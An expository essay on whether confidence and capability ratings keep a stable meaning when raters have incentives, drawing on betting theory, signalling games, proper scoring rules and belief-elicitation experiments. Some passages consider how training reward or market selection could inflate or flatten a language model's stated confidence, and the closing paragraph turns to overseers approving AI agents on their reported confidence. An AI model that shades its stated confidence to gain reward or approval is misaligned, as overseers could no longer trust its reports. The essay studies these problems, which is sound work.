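# Confidence and capability ratings under incentives: whether the numbers given by people and AI systems have a fixed meaning

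## What a confidence or capability rating could mean

A confidence rating is a number someone gives for how likely a claim is to be true. A capability rating is a number someone gives for how well they, or another person or system, can do a task. Weather services publish confidence ratings every day, and employers and teachers ask for both kinds. Developers and users now ask language models for them too. The rater often has something to gain from the number. A high rating may bring a job, a better mark or permission to act without supervision, and it may earn a language model more reward during training. These incentives make it unclear whether the number still stands for one definite state of the rater.

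A job applicant is asked whether she could run a firm's payroll alone within a month and says she is 70% sure. A weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. A language model's answer to a question about tax law ends with "70% sure".

The forecaster's number is the easiest to use. She issues hundreds of forecasts a year, and anyone with the records can check how often it rained after she said 70%. The applicant gives her number once, to a manager who will decide whether to hire her based partly on it, and if he turns her down, nobody will find out whether she was right. He can conclude something from her number only if he has a view of how applicants in her position choose theirs. A developer can check the model much as one would check the forecaster, by asking it ten thousand questions and counting how often it is right when it says 70%. But the model produced "70%" by the same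 process as the rest of its answer, and training shaped that process, possibly with rewards that depended on the number. The confidence a model writes in its answer is called stated confidence, to distinguish it from figures that researchers compute from the probabilities inside the model.

### Checkable events and open scales

All three numbers refer to an event that somebody could in principle check, but a self-rating such as "I am good at payroll, 8 out of 10" does not. Two honest applicants with the same skill may answer 6 and 8 because they picture different people at 10, and no later event would show either to be wrong.

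The difference matters for theory as well as for hiring, because the classic way to give a probability a meaning is to imagine a bet on it. If nobody can verify the event, the bet cannot be settled, so it cannot reveal the rater's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* treat this as a sign that the betting interpretation is incomplete. A reader can often repair an open scale by tying it to an event, for example by asking how many of ten specific payroll runs the rater would finish without an error. An answer of 8 is then a forecast that can turn out false.

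### Three accounts of what fixes the meaning

One tradition defines the number by the bets the rater would accept. De Finetti's *La prévision* (1937) defines a person's probability for an event as the rate at which he would swap an uncertain sum for a sure one. If the forecaster's 70% is her probability in this sense, she would buy or sell, for £7, a ticket that pays £10 if it rains.

The measurement depends on the bet being possible in either direction. In *The subjective theory*, Gillies describes it as a game between a psychologist, Ms A, and her subject, Mr B. Mr B names a betting quotient q. Ms A then chooses a stake S, which may be positive or negative, and Mr B pays her qS in exchange for S if the event occurs. If his own probability is p, his expected gain is S(p − q). If he knew that S would be positive, he would name the lowest q he could, and if he knew that it would be negative,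 he would name the highest. Because he doesn't know the sign of S, only q = p ensures that he doesn't expect to lose, whatever stake Ms A chooses. Gillies compares Mr B to a share dealer whom a customer asks for the value of a share. The dealer has a reason to quote low if he knows that the customer wants to sell, and high if he knows that the customer wants to buy.

So even the definition that turns a belief into a number depends on a payoff designed to favor neither a high number nor a low one. A job interview has no such payoff, because the applicant knows she gains from a high rating.

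Betting also imposes a consistency condition, since an opponent can take money for certain from a rater whose prices break the rules of probability. For example, she might price bets that pay £1 at 50p for rain, 30p for snow, and 70p for "rain or snow", when only one of the two can happen. The opponent buys the combined bet from her for 70p, sells her the separate bets for 80p, and keeps 10p whatever the weather. The condition requires her prices to be consistent with one another, but they can still be wrong about the weather. De Finetti used to have his students name betting quotients for Italian football matches, and he invited the porter to take part. Gillies reports that the porter nearly always did best, because he knew more about football than anyone else.

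The American statistician L. J. Savage defined probability in terms of choices between acts. Roughly, a person finds rain more probable than snow if she would rather stake a prize on rain. This yields a single ordering of events only if her choice does not depend on which prize is at stake, and Savage made that a postulate, P4, in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972). He thought it unreasonable for someone who has guessed about a pair of eggs to reverse the guess when the prize falls from a dollar to a penny. He allowed that she might reverse it when the prize rises, since a penny may not be worth the trouble of thinking. His remedy was to pretend that thinking takes no effort, which he admitted was "far from the truth in actual complicated situations". P4 is an early and exact form of the idea that a rating has a fixed meaning, but Savage assumed it rather than finding it in people's behaviour.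 It also covers only prizes that depend on the event, whereas an applicant's prize depends on her answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* collects many further objections to the betting account. People may refuse to bet, name different prices for buying and selling a bet, or bet to feign an opinion. The bet may also change what it was meant to measure. For example, someone who stakes a large sum on sleeping well tonight may lie awake over it. Eriksson and Rabinowicz consider this last problem fundamental in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*. A person's confidence in a claim can differ from her confidence that it would be true if she bet on it, and her betting rate reflects the latter. Such interference is nearly routine for capability ratings, since an applicant who has bet on passing a test will study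 for it.

If a bet can disturb a belief, the belief presumably existed before the bet. This suggests a second account, on which the number reports a mental state. In "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argue that the main attempts to define degrees of belief by bets and preferences fail, and they propose treating degree of belief as a primitive notion. Philosophers also call it credence, the probability a rater assigns to a claim, whether or not she reports it. On this account, if the applicant's credence is 50%, her rating of 70% is a false report.

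The account leaves open how a number attaches to the state. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who arrived at the betting idea in 1926 independently of de Finetti, considered the obvious answer, the strength of a feeling of conviction, but rejected it because nobody feels strongly about what they take for granted. Gillies adds that when he cuts a slice of bread, he firmly believes it will not poison him but feels nothing in particular. Ramsey instead measured a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it, which leads back towards bets. With a language model, the first question is whether its stated confidence reports any inner state at all, and only experiments on the model can settle that.

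The third account doesn't depend on bets or minds. It starts from a game that the philosopher David Lewis set out in 1969. One player, the sender, observes the state of the world and sends a signal. The other, the receiver, sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both gain if the act fits the state. The simplest version, which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) restates, has two states and two signals. Neither signal is tied to a state beforehand, and if both players swap the two signals in their strategies, their payoffs stay the same. Quine made the point informally in his foreword to Lewis's *Convention*, where he wrote that the syllable "big" could have meant "small" for all we care.

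Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, measures what a signal tells the receiver by how far it changes the probabilities of the states the sender may have seen and of the acts the receiver may choose. Godfrey-Smith explains in his *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* that this change depends on the rule the sender follows and on any errors in perceiving the state or producing the signal. Suppose that half of all applicants can do the job, that every able applicant claims to be at least 70% sure of being able to do it, and that three in five of the others claim the same. An employer who hears the claim should then put the chance that the applicant is able at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or 62.5%. If all the others learn to make the claim too, the figure drops to 50%, the same as before the employer heard the claim. An able applicant may have said and thought the same thing in both cases.

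When senders in different states all send the same signal, they are pooling. In the extreme case, which Skyrms calls a pooling equilibrium, the sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the signal. Skyrms notes that evolution will not settle at a pooling equilibrium in Lewis's game with equally likely states. But the two players in that game have purely common interests, and an applicant who wants the job whether or not she can do it does not share her employer's interests.

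Some pooling occurs because there are too few signals, whatever the motives. With three states and only two signals, Skyrms's players can be right at most two times in three, and a rater who uses only the numbers 80, 90 and 95 creates a similar bottleneck. An informative rating can also be misread. If an applicant from a country where 1 is the top school grade rates herself 1 out of 10, a manager who takes 10 as the top will conclude the opposite of what she meant.

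### Fixed, recoverable and lost meaning

These accounts disagree about what a rating measures, but they can share a test. Let p be the rater's own probability, r the number she reports, and b whatever she stands to gain, so that r = f(p, b).

A report has a fixed meaning if the same number stands for the same state of the rater for every value of b. It has a recoverable meaning if the number changes with b, but a reader who knows b can infer p from r. The meaning is lost if the reader cannot infer p, either because different states produce the same number or because the reader does not know b.

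Suppose that applicants report their credence plus 15 points when a job is at stake. A manager who knows this can subtract 15 and read a 70 as 55. This fails at the top of the scale, where everyone with a credence of 85 or more reports 100 and the manager cannot tell them apart. Subtracting 15 also fails lower on the scale if only half of the applicants add the points and the manager cannot tell which half. A 70 could then mean a credence of 55 or 70. He can still rule out every other credence, so the rating has lost only part of its meaning.

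The same test applies to open scales, with the rater's opinion of her own ability in place of p. It is a weaker test than honesty or accuracy. A forecaster who habitually reports ten points below her credence, however she is paid, gives reports with a fixed meaning, except at the bottom of the scale, where she can't subtract the full ten points. So does a forecaster whose credences are unreasonable, if she always reports them the same way.

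### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Whether the numbers match the world is therefore a separate question, with its own measures. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims are true, so about 70% of the claims that a calibrated rater puts at 70% are true. Resolution is how well the reports separate cases that turn out differently. The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better.

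Suppose three versions of a language model give the same answers to ten questions and differ only in their stated confidence, which we treat as a forecast that the answer is right. Each version correctly answers all five easy questions and two of the five hard ones.

| Version | Confidence on the easy five (5 right) | Confidence on the hard five (2 right) | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
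| A | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| B | 100% | 40% | 0.12 |
| C | 90% | 60% | 0.145 |

Version A gives every answer a confidence of 70%, and 70% of its answers are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its ratings don't help anyone decide which answers to double-check. Version B is just as well calibrated, and it gives higher confidence on easy questions than on hard ones. Version C is miscalibrated, with ratings that are too low on the easy questions and too high on the hard ones. It is still more useful than A for deciding which answers to double-check, because it sorts the questions exactly as B does.

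The Brier score splits into parts that show where the differences come from. The success rate alone contributes 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's success rate and the overall rate, here 0.3² = 0.09 for B and C and zero for A, and it comes off the score. Miscalibration is the average squared distance between the stated number and the success rate of its group, and it goes on. For C that is (0.1² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.025, and 0.21 − 0.09 + 0.025 gives 0.145. (Ten answers are far too few to establish anybody's calibration in practice.)

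The philosopher James Joyce argued in 1998 that one set of probabilities can be better calibrated than another that gives every truth a higher number and every falsehood a lower one. For example, if one claim is true and another is false, a rater who gives both 50% is calibrated. A rater who gives the true claim 90% and the false one 10% is not, even though her rating of each claim is more accurate.

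Version A also shows that ratings can be calibrated and still lose meaning. If the model's internal state differs between easy and hard questions, Version A still rates both at 70, so readers can't recover the difference. The Brier score penalises this pooling. It is also strictly proper, meaning that a rater paid by it expects to do best only by reporting her credence.

### How a payoff reaches a language model

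A job applicant wants the job and can think about how to get it, but it is less clear what it would mean for a language model to have an incentive. A payoff can affect the numbers a model gives in at least three ways, which require very different things of the model.

During training, developers score a model's outputs and adjust its internal parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Skyrms describes a much simpler learner that works similarly. The sender has an urn for each state, with red balls for one signal and black balls for the other. It draws a ball from the urn for the current state, sends the matching signal, and adds another ball of that colour if the receiver then acts correctly. The receiver learns in the same way. Mathematicians have proved that, in the simplest game with equally likely states, the pair ends up signalling perfectly with probability one. Nobody has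 a comparable proof for language models, but the example shows that reward can give a signal meaning even if the learner has no concept of reward. Reward can also remove that meaning. If sending red were rewarded in every state, both of the sender's urns would fill with red balls, and it would end up sending red regardless of the state (pooling), without ever having had a motive to mislead.

A payoff can also be stated in the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. The user might write that a wrong answer loses two points and a blank loses none. To respond to that, the model has to process the sentence as a description of what it stands to gain or lose. This is the only way of introducing a payoff that requires the model to represent it as a payoff.

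Developers also select models when they release one version and drop another, and users do so when they return to the products they like. Skyrms uses a standard equation for such processes, in which the share x of a strategy changes at the rate x(U − Ū), where U is that strategy's payoff and Ū is the population average. Suppose that two versions start with half the market each, that one writes 90% where the other writes 70%, and that users' preference for confident answers gives them payoffs of 1.2 and 1.0 respectively. The average payoff is 1.1, so the confident version's share begins to grow at 0.5 × 0.1, or five percentage points per unit of time. The average rating users see rises, though neither version has changed its ratings.

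The routes also differ in who can find out which incentives shaped a rating. Whoever wrote a prompt can see a payoff stated in it. Developers may know what training rewarded, but users mostly do not, and selection by a whole market may leave no record. The company that trained a model may therefore be able to work out what a 70% rating means when the person who asked the model about tax cannot.

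## Paying for accuracy

The Brier score gives a rater a reason to report her own probability, and three lines of algebra show why. Suppose an experimenter pays her £1 minus her Brier score. Her report r then earns 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. If her own probability is p, her expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)(1 − r²)

= 1 − p + 2pr − r²

= 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

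Only the last term depends on her report, and it costs her money unless r = p. Reporting p is therefore her only best choice, so the rule is strictly proper.

Many reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. Suppose the experimenter paid £1 minus the distance between the report and the outcome. A rater who believed the probability was p and reported r would expect (1 − p) + r(2p − 1), which rises with r whenever p is above one half. So although the formula pays more for reports closer to the outcome, a rater who believed 0.55 and a rater who believed 0.95 would both report 1.

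Rewards for accuracy don't have to be money. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (2017) considers forecasters who want influence over a combined prediction, where an algorithm adjusts each forecaster's weight after every outcome. Honest reporting is their best strategy exactly when the formula for adjusting the weights is a proper scoring rule. Developers can also use proper scoring rules as rewards when training language models.

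The derivation assumes that the rater wants the highest expected payment, understands how the payment depends on her report, and has no other stake in the event or the report, such as a job that depends on the number. Each assumption can fail, and the failures distort the number in different ways.

### Risk aversion and the binarized rule

Many people would rather have £50 for certain than an even chance of £100, so they do not maximise expected money. Economists describe this risk aversion with a utility function that flattens as payments grow. Take a rater whose utility is the square root of her payment and who believes that the event has a probability of 0.8. She chooses r to maximise

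0.8√(1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.2√(1 − r²),

and her best choice is about 0.74. An honest report would pay her 96p if the event happened and 36p if it didn't. Reporting 0.74 pays about 93p and 45p. She gives up 3p in the likely case to gain 9p in the unlikely one, where she would otherwise have little, and her expected payment falls by less than half a penny.

By the same calculation, she reports 0.83 when she believes 0.9 and 0.58 when she believes 0.6. Different beliefs still produce different reports, so a reader who knows her utility function can work out from her report of 0.74 that she believes 0.8. Without that knowledge, the reader can't tell her from a rater who believes 0.74 and cares only about expected money.

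Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, proposed a way around this problem. The experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1 and pays the rater a fixed prize if her squared error is smaller than that number. Her chance of winning is then 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. Because there are only two possible payments, the curve of her utility function doesn't affect which report is best for her. As long as she prefers the prize to no prize, her best report is the one that maximizes her overall chance of winning, which the algebra above shows is r = p.

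Hossain and Okui's participants made predictions closer to the true probabilities under the binarized scoring rule than under the quadratic scoring rule, which pays the Brier score directly in money. Each participant faced both rules. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, gave the two rules to separate groups and got the same results. Many experimental economists soon came to prefer the binarized rule.

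### What happens when people see the odds

A payment rule that works better than its predecessor may still fail to elicit what people believe. An experimenter can check this only by already knowing the belief, so Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told participants the probability they would be asked about. A computer picked one of two urns, and participants learned the chance that it had picked the red one, for example 8 in 10. They were then asked to report that chance, with an $8 prize at stake. Repeating the number they had been given maximized their chance of winning.

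About 60 students at the University of Pittsburgh took part in each version, for ten rounds. All of them learned that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of the prize, but the versions differed in what else they learned about the payment. The last column of the table gives misreports towards 50% as a share of all reports on urns whose stated chance was not 50%.

| Version | What participants learned about the payment | Misreports, all urns | Misreports, stated chance not 50% | Misreports towards 50% |
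|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Odds of winning for every possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Calculator | The same, plus a tool that works out the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| No Information | No odds | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |
| Feedback, rounds 1–2 | Odds they had earned, after each round | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% |
| Feedback, rounds 9–10 | The same | 34.2% | 40.6% | 8.7% |
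| Description | The procedure in words, without odds | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |

When the stated chance was not 50%, showing people the odds raised the share of misreports from about one in five to more than half. The average misreport in the Information version was off by about 17 points, which is too much to be a slip of the cursor.

The odds of winning help explain why participants are tempted to report a chance closer to 50% than the one they were given. With a stated chance of 80%, an honest report wins with a chance of 96% if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. A report of 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. Because the urn is four times as likely to be red, this lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, though gaining 15 points for a loss of 5 can look like a good trade. With an $8 prize, the lower report costs the participant 8 cents on average. Even a report of 60% leaves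 an overall chance of 80%. The term (r − p)² in the derivation means that small misreports barely reduce the chance of winning, whatever the rater believes. A report of 50% wins three times in four whichever urn the computer picked, and several participants gave this as their reason for choosing it.

The calculator helped, which suggests that some people failed to combine the two chances into one. Danz and colleagues attribute roughly a quarter of the misreports in the Information version to this failure, again excluding urns with a stated chance of 50%. They attribute about 38% to the task itself, because that many remained when nobody saw the odds, and the other 37% to some further effect of the incentives. Ordinary risk aversion is unlikely to explain this effect, because the binarized rule should neutralise it and participants' separately measured attitudes to risk didn't predict who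 misreported.

In a further test, 162 people chose directly among the pairs of odds available under the rule, without any mention of beliefs. Most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning, and those who erred again tended to choose pairs with similar odds for both colours. Nobody had told these participants that one choice was best, so their mistakes are less surprising than those of people who had just read that honest answers were in their interest.

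The evidence that showing people the odds increases misreporting is stronger than the evidence that it pulls reports uniformly towards the centre. In the Information version, 28.3% of reports were misreports towards 50% and 17.2% were misreports towards the nearer end of the scale, a difference just short of significance at the 5% level. The difference from the No Information version, where only 5.8% were misreports towards 50%, is much clearer. The Feedback version mainly supports the finding that misreports increase as people learn the odds. Danz and colleagues also describe it as showing a growing bias towards the centre, but in its last two rounds 27.5% of reports moved towards the nearer end and only 8.7% towards the centre.

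Repeating a number is also an unusual test of belief, so participants made two further reports in each round that required them to work out a new probability after seeing balls the computer drew from the chosen urn. A third of these reports in the Information version missed the correct answer by more than 15 points, compared with 25–28% in most other versions. This gap is smaller than the one for the stated chances, as expected when honest people also make mistakes. When the correct answer was moderately far from 50%, 11.6% of the reports in the Information version were exactly 50%, four times the rate in the No Information version.

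This is pooling without any wish to deceive or impress. A report of 50% may come from someone who had just read 20%, 50% or 80%. A reader can't correct for this by moving every report away from the middle, because only some people moved theirs toward it and the reader doesn't know which people did.

Danz and colleagues showed the consequences by repeating Niederle and Vesterlund's 2007 experiment on gender and competition. Participants add two-digit numbers, then choose between a fixed sum per correct answer and a tournament that pays only the best of four. Men enter the tournament more often than women who perform equally well, and Niederle and Vesterlund attributed part of this gap to men's greater confidence. Danz and colleagues had participants report their chances of taking each rank under the binarized rule, and showed the odds to only one group.

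Among participants who did not see the odds, men put their chance of coming first 15 points higher than equally good women did. Taking confidence into account cut the gender gap in tournament entry from 26 points to 15. Among those who saw the odds, the difference in confidence was only 4 points, which could easily be chance, and taking it into account moved the gap in entry from 36 points to 38. More confident people were more likely to enter in both groups. But a researcher with only the second group would have concluded that men and women were equally confident, and that confidence did nothing to explain why men entered more often. Seeing the odds changed men's reports more than women's because men's beliefs were further from the centre to begin with.

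The two groups had only 74 and 68 participants, though. The published standard errors imply that the two confidence gaps differ by 11 points, give or take about 8, so chance could explain the difference. The result is best read as an example of how the bias found with the urns can change a conclusion.

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalysed the original urn data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. An independent experiment would add more evidence than a reanalysis. Lehmann (2025) registered one, titled *Replication*, that asked for the odds of outcomes in the UK National Lottery. He hoped to recruit 140 people at a conference but got eight, and the registry listed no results as of November 2025.

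### A stake in the event

The colour of the urn mattered to the Pittsburgh students only because of the prize, but outside the laboratory people often forecast events that affect them in other ways. Suppose the rater with square-root utility will also receive a £1 bonus if the event happens, perhaps because it is her own project finishing on time. She still believes 0.8, but under the Brier payment she now reports 0.68 instead of 0.74. She is hedging, because a lower report pays her less if the event happens but more if it doesn't, when she has no bonus and needs the money more. A rater who cared only about expected money would ignore the bonus, since it adds the same amount whatever she reports.

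Paying the hedger in chances of a £1 prize makes matters worse. The prize raises her utility by 1 if she has nothing, but only by √2 − 1, or 0.41, if she already has the bonus. In general, if winning is worth k times as much to her when the event happens as when it doesn't, her best report under the binarized rule is

r = pk / (pk + 1 − p).

With p = 0.8 and k = 0.41, she reports 0.62. The binarized rule removes the effect of risk aversion only if the prize is worth the same to her whether or not the event happens, which economists call state-independent utility. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) argues that binarized rules need this condition to elicit true beliefs, and that other scoring rules need risk neutrality as well.

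A reader who knew how the value a rater places on money depends on the event could still recover the rater's belief from the report. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane argued in 1990 that choices between bets cannot reveal this dependence. Suppose one rater gives the event a probability of 1/2 and values money twice as much if it happens as if it doesn't. A second rater gives it a probability of 2/3 and values money equally either way. A bet that pays x if the event happens and y if it doesn't is worth x + y/2 to the first rater and 2x/3 + y/3 to the second. The second sum is always two thirds of the first, so the two raters rank all such bets identically. They also both report 2/3 under the Brier payment.

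One reply is to assume that money has a constant value and accept the probability that follows, which here is 2/3 for both raters. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane used dollars and yen to show that this assumption can be ambiguous. Suppose that a dollar will buy either 100 or 200 yen next month, and that a rater who spends only dollars gives each rate a probability of 1/2. If an experimenter pays her in dollars, she reports 1/2 for the higher rate. If he pays her in yen, she reports 1/3, because a yen is worth half as much to her at the higher rate as at the lower one. An observer who assumed that the yen had a constant value would take 1/3 to be her belief, and he could not tell from her choices that he had picked the wrong currency.

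Another reply is to collect more than choices between bets. In 1983 Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed also asking the person how she would choose if the event had some stipulated probability. Her answers show how much she values money if the event happens and if it doesn't, and together with her actual choices they reveal her probability. But nobody can pay her based on the outcome of an imagined situation, so the method relies on unpaid answers. One can also hold, with Eriksson and Hájek, that credence exists apart from betting. On that view the two raters have different beliefs that their bets don't show. This preserves the idea of belief, but it means that payment alone can't measure it.

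The difficulty is small for many forecasts, because a few pounds are worth about the same to most people whether or not it rains. It is larger for capability ratings, because the event is the rater's own success, and winning money by succeeding may feel different from winning it by luck.

### Betting on oneself

Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, measured how much this difference matters. They call the taste for betting on one's own performance a preference for control. There were signs of it in earlier experiments. In one they describe, participants could bet on either their own quiz answer or a stranger's. Their reported beliefs implied that they should bet on themselves 56% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time. This comparison was hard to interpret because the same preference could have distorted the reported beliefs.

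Many economists elicit such beliefs by matching probabilities. A student reports the chance that she will finish in the top half on a quiz, and a computer draws a number x between 0 and 1. If x is no higher than her report, she wins a prize if she finishes in the top half. If x is higher, she instead gets a lottery that wins the prize with probability x. Her report therefore sets how good the lottery must be before it replaces the bet on herself. If she cares only about winning the prize, she reports the probability she believes. If she also enjoys winning by her own skill, she reports a higher number to keep the bet on herself more often.

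Benoît and colleagues recruited 610 people in Amsterdam and Munich and used this standard method with half of them. For the rest, they replaced the lottery with a second bet on skill. Participants had already tried to reproduce strings of numbers flashed on a screen, and this second bet paid out according to their success in a random round of that task. The researchers adjusted the payment so that the odds matched those of the lottery. These participants would be betting on themselves whatever they reported, so a preference for doing so gave them no reason to inflate the number.

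The average report was 64.2% under the standard method and 54.5% under the new one. If people judged their chances correctly, the average would be 50%, since half of them finish in the top half. The standard method seems to show 14.2 points of overconfidence, but 9.7 of those points disappear when control is no longer at stake. Benoît and colleagues conclude from this that at least 68% of the apparent overconfidence is deliberate overreporting, and that participants raised their reports by about 18% of their true belief. The journal version, Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2022), gives the same two figures.

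With a markup of 18%, a student whose belief is 60% reports about 71%, and a reader who knows the markup can reverse it. But students whose beliefs are about 85% or higher all report 100%, so the reader can't tell those beliefs apart. The exact markup also assumes that winning through the number task is as satisfying as winning through the quiz. Participants had finished the number task before they made their reports, so betting on it may have given them less of a sense of control. The finding that the standard method produces higher reports doesn't depend on that assumption.

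In a second experiment, the same researchers found that people enjoy winning money for having done well but dislike winning it for having done badly. Under the binarized rule, a report above 50% is partly a bet on success and a report below 50% is partly a bet on failure, so a rater with these preferences has a reason to report too high a number on both halves of the scale. Benoît and colleagues suggest that forecasts of outside events may be distorted too, because someone who reports an 80% chance of rain may enjoy being right about the rain more than winning a lottery.

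### Paid and unpaid confidence

Payment can distort reports in many ways, so an experimenter might simply ask people how confident they are. In 2011, researchers at the University of Nottingham compared this approach with a paid one. Their 86 participants had to say which of two cities had the larger population. One group completed the sentence "I am ___% confident that my answer is correct" and earned nothing for the number. The other group chose repeatedly between a sure sum and a bet that paid £10 if their answer was right. Someone who switches to the bet once the sure sum falls to about £6.50 seems to think she has a 65% chance of being right.

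In the unpaid group, confidence exceeded the success rate by an average of 7 points on hard questions and fell short of it by 11.5 on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have often reported. In the paid group, confidence fell short on every question, by 21 points on average. Almost half of the people in this group had an average confidence below 50%, although guessing between two cities is right half the time.

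The researchers suspected that the bets reflected dislike of risk as well as doubt. All participants had earlier priced 25 lotteries with known odds, and the researchers used these prices to estimate how each person valued money and weighted probabilities. Most valued each additional pound almost equally at these sums. But nearly all weighted probabilities unevenly, and the typical participant acted as if a likely win were less likely than it was. Correcting each person's bets for both tendencies reduced average underconfidence from 21 points to 8.6. The correction removed much of the distortion from payment, but it required 25 extra tables per person, and the corrected numbers were more erratic than the unpaid ones.

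Counting errors in both directions, the corrected bets missed the success rates by 11.6 points on average and the unpaid reports by 10.2, a difference too small to show which was more accurate. Even in the unpaid reports, people who avoided risk in the lotteries stated lower confidence in their answers. Cautious people may have more doubts, or they may express the same doubts with lower numbers.

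Other experiments suggest that paid choices can show low confidence even when a preference for betting on oneself should hide it. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (Protte, 2025) revisits a 2005 experiment in which Hoelzl and Rustichini had participants vote on whether a bonus should depend on their performance or on a lottery. When the task was difficult and money was at stake, most participants appeared to expect to do worse than others. A preference for betting on oneself would have pushed votes toward the performance-based bonus.

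Paying people for their answers can also change their confidence ratings, even when the ratings themselves are unpaid. Locke, Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues (2020), in *Priors and payoffs in confidence judgments*, asked people whether a striped pattern tilted left or right and how confident they were. They varied how often each tilt occurred and how many points each correct answer earned. If "left" earns more, it makes sense to answer "left" in doubtful cases, but the extra points don't make that answer more likely to be right. Confidence should therefore depend on the frequencies but not on the points. None of the observers behaved quite like this. One group's confidence depended on neither, and another group's shifted with both, as if an answer worth more points were also more likely to be right.

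Either the paid or the unpaid number could be the rater's actual belief, since she has something to lose by misstating the first and nothing to gain by misstating the second. The Nottingham experiment can't be used to tell which, because it compares confidence with success rates, and someone may honestly believe that she is right more often than she is. The urn experiment avoids that problem, because the experimenters knew what participants should believe, but they paid everyone by the same rule and so had no unpaid reports to compare. Danz and colleagues do cite earlier experiments in which properly designed payments did better than no payment, which is evidence for the paid number. In their own experiment, though, people reported more accurately when they couldn't see the odds, so they couldn't have been weighing them. The experimenters had told them that honesty was best, and only one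 of the 60 accepted the offer to see the exact rule afterwards. Their accuracy may come more from trust, or from the ease of repeating a number they had just read, than from the incentive.

Danz and colleagues go further and question whether people hold exact probabilities at all. A student who thinks only that her answer is more likely right than wrong has no exact probability to report, and the wording or the payment may determine whether she writes 60 or 75. Danz and colleagues therefore suggest asking for less precise answers. An experimenter whose theory predicts a change of behaviour at a 30% chance can ask whether the chance is above or below 30%. One who wants to compare people's confidence can ask them to name the most likely outcome and reward them if they are right. Niederle and Vesterlund used this second method in their original experiment, paying participants $1 for correctly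 guessing their rank. When Recalde and Vesterlund asked 263 people the same question in 2022, women were about 25% less likely than men to guess that they ranked first. A similar gap in confidence disappeared from the more precise reports once participants could see the odds.

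## When the number also decides something

A proper scoring rule gives a rater a reason to be honest only if the score is all she gains from her report. Usually someone will act on the number, and she may care what they do. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a hypothetical mayor who asks the local weather forecaster about the chance of rain before choosing between the town park and a private banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor books it.

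Suppose the mayor pays her £100 minus 100 times her Brier score, the kickback is £9, and he books the hall if she puts the chance of rain at 50% or more. If she believes the chance is 30%, reporting 50% lowers her expected payment for accuracy by £4 (100 × 0.2²) but earns her the £9 kickback. She gains by reporting 50% whenever her belief is between 20% and 50%.

The kickback is a decision payoff, something the rater gains from the decision her report triggers. Boutilier proved that, to make honesty the best choice for a rater with a decision payoff, the payment must equal a proper score minus her gain from the decision. In the example, the mayor would deduct £9 each time he books the hall. An ordinary proper score deducts nothing, so it makes honesty her best choice only if she is indifferent between the decisions or prefers the same ones as the mayor.

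The mayor could instead pay her £9 each time he chooses the park. She would then have £9 either way, so she would have no reason to lie, but he would still need to add a strictly proper score to give her a reason to tell the truth. He may also have to pay her enough to keep her from withdrawing, since she might expect him to book the hall without her advice.

The mayor can deduct the right amount only if he knows the size of the kickback. If he knows only that it lies between £5 and £9, he might deduct £7, leaving her with a stake of at most £2 in either direction. She would then shift her report by at most √(2/100), or about 14 percentage points, and only to push it across the 50% line. Boutilier derives general limits of this kind. The mayor's losses are also limited, because near that line the choice of venue hardly matters to him.

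The scoring rule itself can give a rater a stake in the decision. Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied an expert who has no interest in which action the decision maker takes but is scored only on the action taken, since nobody learns how the others would have turned out. Suppose she believes project A has a 60% chance of success and project B a 20% chance, and a manager will fund whichever she rates higher. If she is paid £1 minus her Brier score, an honest rating earns her an expected 76p if A is funded and 84p if B is funded, because B's outcome is easier to predict. She therefore does better by rating A at 10% and B at 20%, so that the manager funds B, the worse project. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule gives the expert the right incentives when the decision maker picks the action with the highest reported chance of success. The Brier score is symmetric in their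 sense because it treats success and failure alike.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that randomising the decision can restore honest reporting. The decision maker must then sometimes take an option that looks worse, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out. Scores can also fail to reward honest reporting when a forecast changes the chance of the event, for example when an employee gets extra help with a task because of a high self-rating. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) proves that strictly proper scores have this problem under two classes of models.

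### Approval in proportion to the number

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, apply Boutilier's model to the oversight of AI agents. They credit the basic result to him, to Othman and Sandholm, and to Chen and colleagues, who worked out which decision rules preserve honest reporting. Their own question is what happens when the person who needs the report also chooses the approval rule, which determines whether a report leads to permission.

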